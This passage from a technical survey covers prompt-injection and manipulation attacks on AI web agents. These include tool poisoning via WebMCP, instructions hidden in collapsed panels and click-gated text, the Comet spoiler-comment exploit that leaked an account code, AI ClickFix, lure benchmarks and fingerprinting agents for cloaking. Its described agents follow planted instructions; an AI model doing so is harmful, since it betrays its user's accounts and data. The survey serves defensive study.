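*s*(c) ≠ *s*(u) and Bind(*a*, *s*(c)) ≠ Bind(*a*, *s*(u)).

For example, a user may tell an agent to buy a ticket if it costs no more than $600. The agent sees a price of $500 and decides to buy, but the price rises to $700 before the agent clicks. In another of their cases, a subscription box appears on top of the link that the agent is about to click. In a third case, a one-time login code expires before the agent submits it. These changes can happen even when a site isn't hostile. On the Forbes homepage, Jiang and colleagues found an advertisement that loaded late and covered part of the area where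 an agent might click.

Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents on nine constructed pages and five real websites. Seven of the ten failed in all 14 cases. The other three, Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser-Use, avoided the misplaced clicks, apparently because they select an element of the page instead of a position on the screen, but they still failed when prices changed or codes expired. Adding a warning about page changes to one agent's prompt made no measurable difference, whereas an automatic check just before each action blocked every case.

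Jiang and colleagues exclude prompt injection from their study, but an attacker could combine it with the attack they examine. A misplaced click can take the agent to a page the attacker chose, and that page's text enters the next snapshot.

The gap between an agent's screenshot and its next action is long enough to exploit. Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, measured an average gap of 6.51 seconds over ten tasks for a desktop agent running Claude Opus 4.6, with a range of 3.18 to 13.23 seconds. In one experiment, Xu activated a transparent layer over a shop's checkout page one second after the agent's screenshot. When the agent clicked "Place Order", the layer caught the click and sent the form to a different address. This worked in every trial with Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.6-plus, and in 91% of trials with GPT-4o.

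Xu's attacker had code running in the user's desktop session, for instance through a malicious browser extension, which is more access than a website gets. A third-party script in the shop's page could add a similar layer. The script couldn't normally detect when the agent takes its screenshots, but here it wouldn't need to, because the layer is transparent and the screenshot would have looked the same if the layer had been active from the start. The experiment therefore reveals less about timing than about screenshots, which don't show which element will receive a click.

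### Tool descriptions that visitors never see

WebMCP, a proposed browser feature, lets scripts send text to AI agents without putting it in the page. Under the Web Machine Learning Community Group's *WebMCP* specification, a page can offer "tools", which are JavaScript functions with a plain-language description and a structured definition of their inputs. A shop might offer a tool that adds an item to the cart, so an agent can call it directly instead of looking for the right button.

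The page supplies the tools and the browser passes them to the agent. Brosset (2026) explains that the browser translates them into the format of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to outside software. Technical notes from a W3C Community Group distinguish tools that a developer defines in HTML forms from tools that a script registers.

A script can register a WebMCP tool without adding any text to the DOM. The tool's description then doesn't appear on the screen, in the accessibility tree, or in a search of the live DOM, which would have found LANTERN. A static fetcher doesn't receive it either. But an agent that supports WebMCP has to read the description to decide when the tool is useful.

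An attacker can exploit this by writing instructions into the tool's description. This technique is already used against ordinary MCP servers, and the security company Invariant Labs named it "tool poisoning". *MCPTox* (2025) explains that the agent reads the poisoned description while planning and treats the malicious command as a required step in using the tool. The command can take effect before the agent calls any tool.

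*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) simulated a third-party script that interfered with a website's tools. AI agents had to save a research article, email a sales report, complete a purchase or update a graphics driver. An attack succeeded if the agent called the malicious tool, which immediately sent data from the task to the attacker.

| Attack | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | User's task completed |
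|---|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction in a new tool's description | 78% | 38% | 62% | 81% |
| An instruction within a 1,203-word description | 35% | 0% | 72% | 85% |
| Replacing a legitimate tool after a trigger | 100% | 100% | 82% | 18% |
| Registering a malicious tool first, under the legitimate tool's name | 100% | 100% | 100% | 17% |

Instructions in tool descriptions succeeded 59% of the time on average and usually left the user's task intact. Replacing a tool succeeded more often but usually broke the task, which might alert the user. In a separate test, a malicious tool with neutral wording never succeeded. This is good evidence that the agents called malicious tools because of their descriptions, not merely because they were available.

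Timing mattered too. Poisoned descriptions succeeded 82% of the time if the script added them before any sensitive information had entered the task, but only 28% of the time if it added them just before the final action. In the timing test for replaced tools, the attack always worked if the script made the switch before the agent started, and never worked later. Lee and colleagues conclude that the switch must happen before the agent first calls the tool, but the deadline appears to be earlier, because the attack also failed when the script made the switch after the agent had listed its tools but before it had called one.

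A hostile script inside a shop's page could already rewrite the page or copy what a customer types. With a poisoned tool, it could also collect information that the agent passes along from its conversation with the user or from earlier steps of the task.

WebMCP is still experimental. Its specification is a Draft Community Group Report, which is not a W3C standard or on the track to become one. Chrome launched an early preview in February 2026. According to Chrome's documentation (2026), last updated on 1 September, developers can join an origin trial, which lets participating sites use an unfinished feature with ordinary visitors. MCP Playground, a third-party site, dates the current draft to 26 August and mentions more than 100 open issues.

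According to W3C (2025) minutes from 11 December, the group behind the proposal put prompt injection at the top of its list of concerns and divided it into attacks through tool descriptions, tool outputs and tool inputs. But Di Maio noted in a post to a W3C mailing list that the security section of the specification's 27 February 2026 draft contained only a reminder that linked to a separate document. At a meeting on 14 May, the group still had no formal threat model, according to W3C (2026) minutes. One member suggested moving the separate document into the specification, and the group decided to ask W3C's architecture, security and privacy groups for an early review. The group has probably written the security section since then, because an unofficial copy of the project's *security privacy questionnaire* refers to security and privacy sections in the specification.

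*Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP*, a set of W3C slides, left open how much the specification should do about malicious tools and how much it should leave to agents. The slides also raise the question of whether the site or the agent is responsible when a user only wants to view a final cart and the agent misunderstands the site's tool. Chrome expects agents to cope with hidden instructions in tool names, parameters and descriptions, and with malicious text in a tool's output. But it also acknowledges, in guidance quoted by Search Engine Journal, that nobody can guarantee safety inside the model itself.

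The draft includes a function, `requestUserInteraction()`, that asks for the user's input when an agent runs a tool. This could catch an honest mistake before a purchase goes through. But if the tool's own code has to make the request, a malicious tool can leave it out.

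## Instructions behind a click, a hover or a collapsed element

WebMCP tool descriptions never appear on the screen, but far more web text is hidden only until a visitor clicks or hovers. Shops put delivery terms in collapsed panels, forums cover plot spoilers, and booking forms explain a charge in a tooltip that opens when the visitor hovers over a question mark. Someone can hide instructions to an AI system in any of these.

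Some of this text is already in the DOM before anyone acts, and some is added only afterward. Three more harmless marker words on the hotel's page show the difference. FERN is in a paragraph inside a closed `details` element (HTML's built-in folding panel) with the heading "Pets and parking". GORSE is in a tooltip that CSS hides with `display: none` until the pointer moves over a question mark beside the price. HAZEL stays on the hotel's server until someone clicks "Show house rules" and a script requests it.

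### Text that the page already contains

The server sends FERN and GORSE in its first reply. A static fetcher doesn't apply the page's styling and usually ignores whether a panel is open, so it will probably return both words as ordinary text.

A tool that works through a browser may or may not return FERN. *Implement auto-expanding details* (Arhar, 2021) describes a change to the HTML standard that lets a browser's find-in-page search reach text inside closed panels and open the panel that contains the match. The browser keeps the closed contents in the page but skips drawing them, using the style `content-visibility: hidden`. A search of the DOM would find FERN. Google's tutorial for web developers, *Details and summary*, mistakenly describes collapsed content as not part of the DOM, so a developer who believed it might expect the search to miss FERN.

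The `textContent` property returns FERN, but `innerText` should leave it out. Firefox has excluded text with this style since version 101, according to mrobinson's bug report *Content hidden with content-visibility*. Nguyen's *testRunner.dumpAsText() should skip content-visibility* (2024) mentions that `innerText` also skips it in WebKit, the engine behind Safari.

Accessibility snapshots normally leave FERN out too. Playwright's *Aria snapshots* documentation describes them as a text version of the accessibility tree, and browsers generally omit a closed panel's contents from that tree so that screen readers don't read them aloud. Content outside the tree doesn't appear in the snapshot, according to the documentation for Vitest, a testing tool that uses the same format. The result can depend on the version of Playwright, because a code change, *chore(breaking): do not include hidden elements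 in aria snapshot*, removed some hidden elements that earlier versions had included.

The snapshot still includes the panel's heading, which is in a `summary` element. These elements generally expose an "expanded" or "collapsed" state (scottohara.me, 2022), so a browser agent can tell that the page has a collapsed section called "Pets and parking". If its user has a dog, the agent has good reason to click, and its next snapshot after the click will contain FERN.

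Some panels that developers build themselves close differently, by shrinking to zero height and clipping whatever doesn't fit. They look just as closed to a person as the hotel's, but their text usually remains in both `innerText` and the accessibility tree, so an agent can receive it without clicking. Spoiler covers have the same effect if they only paint over the text.

GORSE, in the tooltip, is normally absent from the accessibility tree until someone hovers over the button. But many developers link a tooltip to its button as a description to help screen-reader users, and the browser then puts the text in the tree even while the tooltip is invisible. Playwright's snapshot would probably still omit GORSE, because its format lists each element's role, name and state and has no obvious place for a description. Another tool that reads the tree might include it. The simplest tooltips store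 their text in an HTML attribute, which many text converters discard.

### Text that an action brings into the page

Before the click, HAZEL is not in the served HTML, the script files or the DOM. A script also adds DAHLIA on a click, but DAHLIA could have been in the script file from the start, where an investigator could have found it by searching. HAZEL is harder to find because the server sends it only in response to the click and can decide at that moment what to send.

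Many ordinary features work this way, including comments that load on request, dialogs that fetch their contents when opened, and feeds that grow as the visitor scrolls. Static and rendering fetchers miss such text, as Writesonic found with text that loads when the visitor scrolls.

| Marker word | Static fetcher | Rendering fetcher | Browser agent | Sighted person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FERN: in a closed `details` element | usually | with `textContent`, but not with `innerText` | from the raw DOM, or after opening the panel | after opening the panel |
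| GORSE: in a tooltip that appears on hover | usually | with `textContent`, but not with `innerText` | from the raw DOM, or after hovering | after hovering |
| HAZEL: fetched from the server on a click | no | no | after clicking | after clicking |

An instruction placed where HAZEL is reaches fewer AI systems than one placed where FERN is. To read it at HAZEL, an agent must be able to click, and the user's task must give it a reason to click that particular button. An agent that only needs the room price may never open the house rules.

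Instructions that appear only after an interaction are harder for scanners to find. A scanner could press every button on a page, but on a live site some buttons place orders, send messages or delete things. The number of possible page states also doubles with each panel that can be open or closed, so a page with ten panels has 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Most panels don't affect each other, so a scanner could usually open them one at a time, but an attacker could write a script that adds the text only after a particular sequence of actions.

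### The spoiler in the Reddit comment

Brave's 2025 demonstration against Perplexity's Comet browser used a spoiler-tagged Reddit comment whose text was already in the page, so nobody had to uncover it for Comet to read it. When Chaikin and Sahib asked for a summary, Comet gave its model part of the page, including the hidden comment, without separating that text from the user's request.

The assistant then followed the comment's instructions in four steps:

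1. It opened the user's Perplexity account page and read the email address there.
2. It went to a variant of Perplexity's web address that counts as a different site, so the user's existing login didn't apply. It started a new login with the email address, and Perplexity sent a one-time code.
3. It opened Gmail, where the user was already logged in, and read the code.
4. It posted the email address and the code as a reply to the Reddit comment.

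An attacker who read the reply could have used the two to take over the user's Perplexity account without the user doing anything beyond asking for the summary.

A browser's same-origin policy normally stops code on one website from reading data on another. It didn't help here because no code from Reddit was reading Gmail. The attacker only needed to be able to post a comment, and the assistant itself visited each site with the user's logins and carried the information between them.

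The spoiler tag hid the instructions from people, but Brave's demonstration doesn't show that it made Comet more likely to follow them. The same comment would probably have reached the model without the tag too. Brave's post describes one successful attack and gives no success rate, so it is good evidence that Comet read hidden text and could act on it, but weak evidence of how often it would have done so.

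Brave reported the flaw to Perplexity on 25 July 2025. Perplexity acknowledged it and issued a first fix two days later, but Brave found the fix incomplete on 28 July and sent more details. On 11 August, Brave gave a week's notice that it would publish. A test on 13 August suggested that Perplexity had patched the flaw, and Brave published on 20 August. Later tests showed that the fix was still incomplete, and Brave reported the problem again. Chaikin and Sahib don't describe what Perplexity changed, so it isn't clear whether Comet stopped reading covered text or only became better at refusing such instructions.

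Brave's Chaikin and Sahib recommended that browsers separate the user's request from page content, check the model's proposed actions against that request, ask the user before sensitive steps, and keep agentic browsing apart from ordinary browsing. None of these measures is specific to spoiler tags, and all would apply equally to visible instructions. That seems right, since hiding the text behind a spoiler tag contributed little to the attack.

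Brave later reported more flaws of this type in Comet and other AI browsers. Brave's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* describes one that worked through Comet's screenshot feature. *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, on Sahib's website, claims that OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations in its ChatGPT Atlas browser, though this is Brave's own account.

### ClickFix, with a computer as the victim

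Comet's assistant received the instructions without clicking the spoiler, but an attack called ClickFix requires the victim to click. Attackers use a web page with a fake error message or a fake check that the visitor is human to persuade a person to click a button, open a terminal (a window for typing commands) and run a malicious command. Because a person runs the command, the attack can get past automated security tools (Microsoft, 2025). Criminals were still using ClickFix against people in August 2026, when Microsoft (2026) described a campaign that installed password-stealing software on Macs.

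Security researcher Johann Rehberger adapted ClickFix for AI systems that operate a whole desktop. *AI ClickFix*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, describes a demonstration he presented at a workshop in May 2025. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet visited a page that resembled a human-verification check and clicked its "Show Instructions" button. A script then copied a command to the clipboard, and the page revealed the remaining steps: find the terminal icon, click it, paste and press Return. The agent carried them out.

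This is a true test of interaction-gated text, since the steps appeared only after the agent clicked. The command was even better hidden because it was on the clipboard, which a page snapshot doesn't include. The agent could therefore paste the command without having read it, although someone who inspected the script would have found it.

Rehberger gives no success rate, but he reports that the attack reproduced well and that Claude rarely refused, especially after he changed wording that made the page look like an ordinary CAPTCHA. He suspects that Claude had learned to hand CAPTCHAs over to the user. In another version, he put the command on the page as plain text and asked the agent to type it. This also worked well, so the click was not essential, at least against this model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is now old, and results for newer models look quite different.

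### Visible lures that lead to hidden instructions

Most experiments in this area start with a visible lure, such as a pop-up or a fake notice, which the agent receives without doing anything special. Any gated material is on the page that the lure's button opens. These experiments show how readily agents click on things unrelated to their task, which an attacker with gated text also needs to know.

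Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, studied only clicks. They gave agents 18 everyday tasks on copies of six popular websites, including Gmail, Amazon and LinkedIn, and planted persuasive text with a button or link in places where ordinary users can write. They combined seven principles of human persuasion with five techniques for manipulating language models, which gave 630 test cases per model. An attack succeeded if the agent clicked through to the attacker's site.

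Agents clicked in 25% of runs on average, from 13% for GPT-5 to 43% for DeepSeek-R1. Llama 4 Maverick's low rate of 17% may partly reflect limited ability, since it completed only 22% of the ordinary tasks when there was no attack.

Agents clicked injected buttons much more often than injected links. In a controlled comparison on the Gmail copy, with 35 matched pairs of injections, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-OSS-120B each clicked 46% of buttons and 6% of links, while Gemini 2.5 Flash clicked 66% and 9%. The agents received only the accessibility tree, so the shape and colour of the buttons can't explain the difference. The models must have been responding to the text and to the element's role as a button.

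Korgul and colleagues also varied the injection's location on the LinkedIn copy, where the agent had to find out which countries a job candidate could work in. Three open-source models followed the injection 4% of the time when it was in a random post in the main feed and 9% of the time when it was in the candidate's own post. On the candidate's profile, which the agent opened by clicking the name, the rates were 29% for the recommendations and 52% for the "About" section. When the user told the agent to look in "About", the rate there rose to 59%.

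An instruction may therefore be more effective where the agent has gone to look for an answer. This matters for gated text because an agent usually opens a panel to find information it needs. But the experiment didn't isolate the effect of the click. The "About" section was also the place most likely to contain the answer, and the agent might have trusted it just as much if it had been visible from the start.

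Attacks also succeeded more often when the injected text mentioned the user's task. Korgul and colleagues reworded the 35 injections to match one task on the calendar site and one on the food-delivery site. Across the six models, successful attacks rose from 7 to 39 out of 210 on the calendar site and from 14 to 35 on the delivery site. They chose the two most vulnerable tasks for this test and warn against generalising from it. An attacker who hides text behind "Show house rules" gets some of this matching automatically, since only agents interested in house rules will click.

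#### What happens after the click

*LoginTrap* followed agents through a pop-up to a forged login page. Guo and colleagues copied 80 real web pages and added a pop-up to each. The pop-up had a message that made logging in seem necessary, a fake login button and a working close button. They gave the agents 1,175 ordinary tasks, such as looking up information or comparing products. A language model wrote each pop-up from the page's content without knowing the user's task, and two other models tested the wording before the experiment.

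Browser-Use, an open-source agent, clicked the fake button in 93% of tasks and entered sensitive information in 86% when running GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 or DeepSeek-V3.2. In a second comparison, Guo and colleagues kept GPT-4o and varied the agent software. The attack's average success rate was 79%, with a range from 68% to 89%.

Both agents and people could see the pop-up, so LoginTrap does not test hidden text. However, the login form that collected the data was on another page, so a scanner that examined only the first page would have found the pop-up but missed the form. The agents had the (invented) personal details in their prompts from the start, which favoured the attacker. An agent without access to the user's details could have clicked the button but would have had nothing to enter.

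In *ANGLER*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) put an actual instruction behind the click. They built a benchmark of nine simulated websites and an automated attacker that learned from its earlier attempts. In the attacks through web content, the agent first encountered a button or link, for instance in a pop-up. Clicking it opened another page with a second text meant to make the agent complete the attacker's goal, such as sending a message or changing an account setting. Huang and colleagues checked the website's final state to see whether the goal had been achieved and had lasted.

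The results for pop-ups differ enormously between models.

| Model | Clicked the pop-up | Completed the attacker's goal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 42.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 69.7% | 18.6% |
| Qwen3-VL | 69.2% | 8.0% |
| GLM-5V-Turbo | 63.1% | 37.9% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 45.6% | 8.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| All eight | 52.4% | 17.1% |

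Agents clicked on pop-ups about twice as often as on instructions in ordinary page content (52.4% against 25.8%), but they completed the attacker's goal about equally often in both cases (17.1% against 15.9%). A conspicuous lure can get an agent to click without making it fully carry out the instructions behind the click.

Agents that clicked went on to do what the attacker wanted much more often in LoginTrap than in ANGLER. A likely reason is that LoginTrap only required them to fill in a form, while about a third of the goals in ANGLER needed at least ten actions. Filling in a login form is also a normal step after clicking a login button, so the agent has less reason to reconsider.

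The low figures for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 are the best evidence that newer models have become harder to lure. LoginTrap tested only older models, so its 93% click rate probably overstates the risk for an agent running either of these two. The comparison isn't exact, because the two studies used different agent software, websites and pop-ups. When the attacker's text was part of the user's own message, both newer models still completed the attacker's goal in roughly a third of runs or more. A web page can't normally put text there, but software that copies page content into the user's message could.

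#### Instructions spread over several pages

An attacker can also split an instruction across several pages. In *WebTrap*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2026) placed three texts along a route through a simulated website. The first looked like a navigation hint and didn't mention the attacker's goal. The second presented that goal as a prerequisite for finishing the user's task. The third, at the entrance to a restricted area, told the agent to go in, carry out the goal and then return to the user's task.

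Each text was visible on its page, but the agent received the second and third only if it clicked through to them. A scanner that checked only the first page would have found a fairly innocent-looking hint. The attacker needed to know the site's layout and be able to write on up to three pages, which is more access than a single commenter usually has.

Liu and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus with long, medium and short tasks on an imitation of GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The agent completed the attacker's whole goal in 67% of the long tasks, 58% of the medium ones and 50% of the short ones. These percentages are consistent with 24 runs per length, so the gap between long and short tasks would be only four runs. The best competing attack succeeded less often at every length, with 58%, 25% and 29% respectively.

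In the long tasks across all the simulated websites, the agent achieved both the attacker's goal and the user's in 48% of runs. A user who received the expected answer might not notice the attack. Liu and colleagues suggest that the longer agents follow a path, the more inclined they become to continue along it. In a separate test with file folders, as the model's history grew, it became more likely to continue in the same direction and worse at recognising correct paths. This supports their explanation but doesn't show that this tendency caused the results on the websites.

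A defensive instruction in the system prompt reduced the damage, but the agent still began to follow the injected texts in 92% of the long GitLab tasks and completed the attacker's goal in 29%. The strictest filter, which examined each piece of a page separately, reduced completed attacks to 4%, but it also lowered the agent's success on the user's own task under attack from 75% to 58%.

The five experiments differ in what the agent's click reveals.

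| Experiment | What the agent receives first | What it receives only after clicking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rehberger's ClickFix | a fake check with a button | the instructions, on the same page | worked, with no success rate |
| TRAP | persuasive text with a button or link | not tested | 25% clicked |
| LoginTrap | a visible pop-up | a forged login form on another page | 93% clicked, 86% entered data |
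| ANGLER, pop-ups | a visible pop-up | a second instruction on another page | 52% clicked, 17% completed the goal |
| WebTrap, GitLab tasks | a navigation hint | two more texts on later pages | 50% to 67% completed the goal |

Rehberger's demonstration is the only one of the five that gates instructions within a single page, and it includes no numbers. None of the five compares an instruction in open view with the same instruction behind a click, so these results don't show whether gating makes a model more or less likely to follow it.

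### Collapsed text is ordinary web design

Closed panels are very common on the web, and nearly all of them are there to save space, so an AI system has little reason to distrust text just because a person would have to open it. The `details` element is a standard part of HTML and has been widely available in browsers since July 2022, according to Web Platform DX's *&lt;details&gt;*. Google teaches developers to build lists of frequently asked questions and similar content from several such panels, all closed when the page loads. Browser makers changed find-in-page so that people could search closed panels, which suggests they did not consider the text marginal.

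The closed state counts as evidence of an attack only to the extent that planted instructions are in closed panels more often than ordinary text is. In terms of odds,

odds of an attack, given a closed panel = odds of an attack × *P*(closed | planted) / *P*(closed | ordinary).

If 10% of planted instructions and 10% of ordinary paragraphs were in closed panels, being in one would not be evidence that a paragraph was planted. Even if planted instructions were five times as likely as ordinary paragraphs to be in closed panels, a paragraph in one would still be very unlikely to be planted, because planted instructions are rare. The actual ratio between the two rates is unknown.

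A system that discarded all collapsed text would also fail at ordinary tasks. The hotel's rule about dogs is in the same panel as FERN, and an agent that ignored the panel might book a room for someone whose dog can't stay there. Similar panels often contain cancellation terms, allergy information and delivery charges, which users particularly want an assistant to read for them.

The text's content is a better guide than its position. A closed panel called "Pets and parking" should contain rules for guests. An instruction there for an AI assistant to open the user's mailbox is suspicious, and would be just as suspicious in the page's first paragraph. Who wrote the text also matters. The hotel wrote its own panel, but anyone with a Reddit account could have written the comment that Comet followed.

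Text that no visitor can reveal is more suspicious than text behind a click or hover. A person can open the panel with FERN, find a strange instruction and report it. The hotel's styling hides BIRCH permanently, and no button displays it. Permanently hidden text still isn't proof of an attack, because developers also hide labels for screen readers and leave unused text in their pages.

A security check run before a click can't cover text that arrives with the click, like HAZEL. An agent that relies on such checks has to repeat them on newly revealed text after each action.

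## How a site recognises an AI agent and sends it a different page

People and AI agents both receive the word HAZEL when they click "Show house rules" on the hotel's page. The hotel's server sends the word ELDER only to visitors it classifies as AI agents, so a person can't get it by clicking anything on the page. To do this, the site has to recognise agents and then choose a page for each visitor.

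Sites were recognising certain visitors and sending them different pages before AI agents existed. Zychlinski (2025), in *A Whole New World*, mentions spammers who show Google's crawler a page written to rank well in search results, and phishing sites that show security companies a harmless page while people get the fraudulent one. Cloaking against AI agents reverses the phishing arrangement by sending the harmless page to people and the malicious one to the agent.

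### What a site learns from the request

A web request normally includes a user-agent string, which names the software sending it. AI fetchers such as OpenAI's ChatGPT-User identify themselves this way. An impostor can copy the string but can't easily send requests from the IP addresses OpenAI publishes, so a site that checks both can tell the real fetcher from an impostor.

Many AI systems don't announce themselves this way. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026) used unique strings to match chatbots to the visitors that had collected web pages for them. Duck.ai's visitor used its declared name, DuckAssistBot, but the chatbot Solar got its text through visitors that looked like ordinary Chrome, Safari, Firefox and Edge browsers. Claude got its text through Bravebot, a search engine's crawler, so a site that served a special page only to visitors identified as Claude would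 not have sent that page to Bravebot.

Browser agents are even harder to recognise from the request. Many use a browser built on Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, and send the same generic user-agent string as a person's browser. An agent that runs on the user's own computer also has the user's home IP address (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026, *FP-Agent*).

A newer mechanism, Web Bot Auth, lets an agent prove who operates it. The operator keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public key. The agent's software signs part of a request with the secret key, and the site checks the signature with the public one. An impostor that copies the agent's name still can't produce a valid signature. Fayolle and colleagues saw ChatGPT Agent send two headers used for this, `signature` and `signature-agent`. But the mechanism is voluntary, and Wang and colleagues list Atlas, Browser-Use,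 Comet and Skyvern as agents that don't take part. Agents that do take part can choose which requests to sign, so a site can't conclude from a missing signature that the visitor is a person.

A site can also examine traits that the visitor never meant as identification, such as the type of network it connects from. ChatGPT Agent always reached the test sites of Fayolle and colleagues from the infrastructure of Cloudflare, a company that provides hosting and security for many websites. The cloud versions of Browser-Use and Skyvern each arrived from about 35 different networks because they route their traffic through home internet connections, so their addresses looked much like those of ordinary internet users.

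A site can also examine the unencrypted greeting that a visitor's software sends to start an encrypted connection. The greeting lists the encryption methods and options the software supports, which differ between programs. Fayolle and colleagues used a standard method called JA4 to reduce each greeting to a short code, and found 21 codes among all their visitors. ChatGPT Agent had a code that no other visitor used. Agents on the researchers' own computers mostly shared theirs with ordinary Chrome, the browser they were running.

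The remaining headers can contradict each other. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues recorded six agents on a test site. AutoGen's requests usually identified the browser as Edge in one header and as headless Chrome in another. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT identified the browser as headless Chrome and left out the header that gives the visitor's preferred language. Browser-Use included that header, but 89% of its requests combined header values in ways the researchers consider impossible for a real browser. An example would be a request for an image embedded in a page, with a header indicating that the request didn't come from any page.

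### What a script can add

Once the page has loaded, its scripts can inspect the browser for signs of automation. The best-known sign is the `navigator.webdriver` property, which browsers set to true when an automation program controls them. Fayolle and colleagues found that this property was enough to recognise three common automation tools, Selenium, Playwright and Puppeteer, in their standard configurations.

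Scripts can also read the screen size, the installed fonts and the number of processor cores. These details reveal little about an agent running on someone's laptop, because they describe the laptop. But agents that run in a company's data centre often report the same unusual configuration every time. Separate studies by Wang and colleagues and by Fayolle and colleagues both found that ChatGPT Agent had a screen of 1280 by 960 pixels and 13 processor cores, so this is unlikely to be a quirk of one test site.

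Some agents, including Claude for Chrome, run as browser extensions. According to Zychlinski, a script can look for an extension's unique identifier or for files that the extension loads into the page. Finding either shows only that the user has installed the extension, and they may still be reading the page without its help.

A site can learn more from how a visitor behaves. Wang and colleagues recorded how seven agents typed, scrolled and used the mouse, and compared this with how students did the same tasks.

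- **Typing.** ChatGPT Agent, Atlas and Comet pasted whole passages into text boxes. ChatGPT Agent used the Windows shortcut Ctrl+V even when its browser claimed to be on a Mac. Claude normally changed a box's contents without pressing any keys, but typed when the prompt told it to, with less than a millisecond between keys. Manus, Browser-Use and Skyvern typed with average gaps of 1 to 10 milliseconds. The students were far slower and much less regular, and they often pressed a key before releasing the last one.
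- **Scrolling.** The agents moved the page in jumps. Some went straight to the element they wanted, which suggests that they read the DOM. Others scrolled a little at a time, as an agent that relies on screenshots would have to.
- **Mouse movement.** The agents' pointers appeared at the place they were about to click, with no path leading there. The students' pointers travelled across the screen.

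A site can also test how visitors interact with a page to learn something about them. Kang and colleagues built a panel with a button that appeared only when the pointer was over the panel, the same kind of gate as the hotel's tooltip. Of the six agents, only AutoGen and Browser-Use clicked the button.

### How reliable recognition is

Wang, Fayolle and Kang each trained classifiers to identify visitors and evaluated the classifiers with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. For Comet, for example, *precision* is the share of visits labelled as Comet that came from Comet, and *recall* is the share of Comet's visits that received the label.

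F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect classifier scores 1. The scores in the table are averages over all the types of visitor in each study.

| | Wang and colleagues | Fayolle and colleagues | Kang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents | seven, with 1,000 runs each | six | six, with 30 runs each |
| Human comparison | 56 students on their own computers | the researchers, on two Linux machines | 30 people, on the researchers' laptop |
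| Network address | not tested | 0.54 | not tested |
| Encrypted connection | not tested | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| HTTP headers | not tested separately | not tested separately | 0.79 |
| Request timing | not tested | not tested | 0.85 |
| Browser traits | 0.82 | 0.93 | not tested separately |
| Typing, scrolling and mouse | 0.999 | not tested | 1.00 |
| All the study's signals | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

In Wang's study, visitors booked a flight, shopped online, and read and answered a forum thread. The site gave each visitor a separate copy of the pages at a random address, which kept stray crawlers out of the data. Fayolle and colleagues asked agents to fill in a short form and didn't study behaviour. Kang and colleagues led each visitor through seven pages, including one with a delayed reply and one whose buttons had misleading internal labels.

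A public website might recognise agents less reliably than these near-perfect totals suggest. All three classifiers had to distinguish a few known programs on a small number of machines, and the human comparison was weak each time. To protect participants' privacy, Kang's study had them all use the same laptop, so the human network traits came from one computer. Fayolle's study, which used two machines, has the same problem. Wang's students used their own computers, but most of the agents ran on the researchers' three test machines, so the classifier could partly have learned to recognise those machines. Wang and colleagues warn that people and agents may share browser traits more often in practice.

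Accuracy also fell on unfamiliar tasks. When Wang and colleagues trained the classifier on two tasks and tested it on the third, the score for behaviour alone fell from 0.999 to between 0.63 and 0.80. With browser traits included, it stayed between 0.93 and 0.97, but these traits came from the same machines as in training. Kang's perfect score for behaviour may also depend on the test site. Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Skyvern all skipped the last scenario in every run, and the inputs to Kang's classifier included which pages each visitor had reached. That information helps separate visitors on the test site but not on a hotel's site.

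An agent's behaviour can also change between versions or configurations, which would make an old behavioural profile unreliable. Wang's version of Skyvern typed up to 20 characters of a text key by key, while Kang and colleagues recorded almost no keystrokes from Skyvern. A different version or configuration would explain this. Wang's results also don't show how well agents could hide by imitating human mouse movements. *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (2026) points out that Wang's published features leave out cursor speed and acceleration, which a site might need to spot an imitation.

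In Kang's study, network traits could not separate some agents. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT were so similar that a classifier using only the encrypted connection, or only the headers, scored 0 for Gemini. Kang and colleagues suggest that the three products may share infrastructure. The researchers may instead have run all three models in similar browsers of their own, as developers usually do with computer-use models. An attacker may not care which of the three is visiting, since they can word a planted instruction for any of them.

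#### Cloudflare's free controls

Wang and colleagues also turned on two free Cloudflare controls that block AI bots and sent the seven agents to the site again. Only Manus failed to complete the tasks. Cloudflare lists Manus as a verified bot, so it probably recognised Manus because Manus identifies itself. Cloudflare also blocked some requests from Anthropic's and Perplexity's servers, but the requests that Claude and Comet needed for the tasks came from the browser on the user's computer.

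Wang's classifier recognised all seven agents, but the comparison with Cloudflare's controls favours it heavily. The researchers had trained it on the same agents, tasks and site, whereas Cloudflare's controls have to work on millions of sites without blocking customers. The result is better evidence of how much bot detection an ordinary site gets for free than of the classifier's advantage. It is consistent with Fayolle's tests, in which most agents passed Cloudflare's free bot controls.

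#### What an attacker needs

A site that blocks agents has to avoid blocking people, and this is difficult when agents are rare. Suppose that 1% of visits come from agents, and that a classifier flags 99% of the agents and 1% of the people. The share of flagged visits that really come from agents is then

0.01 × 0.99 / (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.99 × 0.01) = 50%.

Half of the flagged visitors would be people. A shop that blocked every flagged visitor would lose customers, so it needs a much lower error rate.

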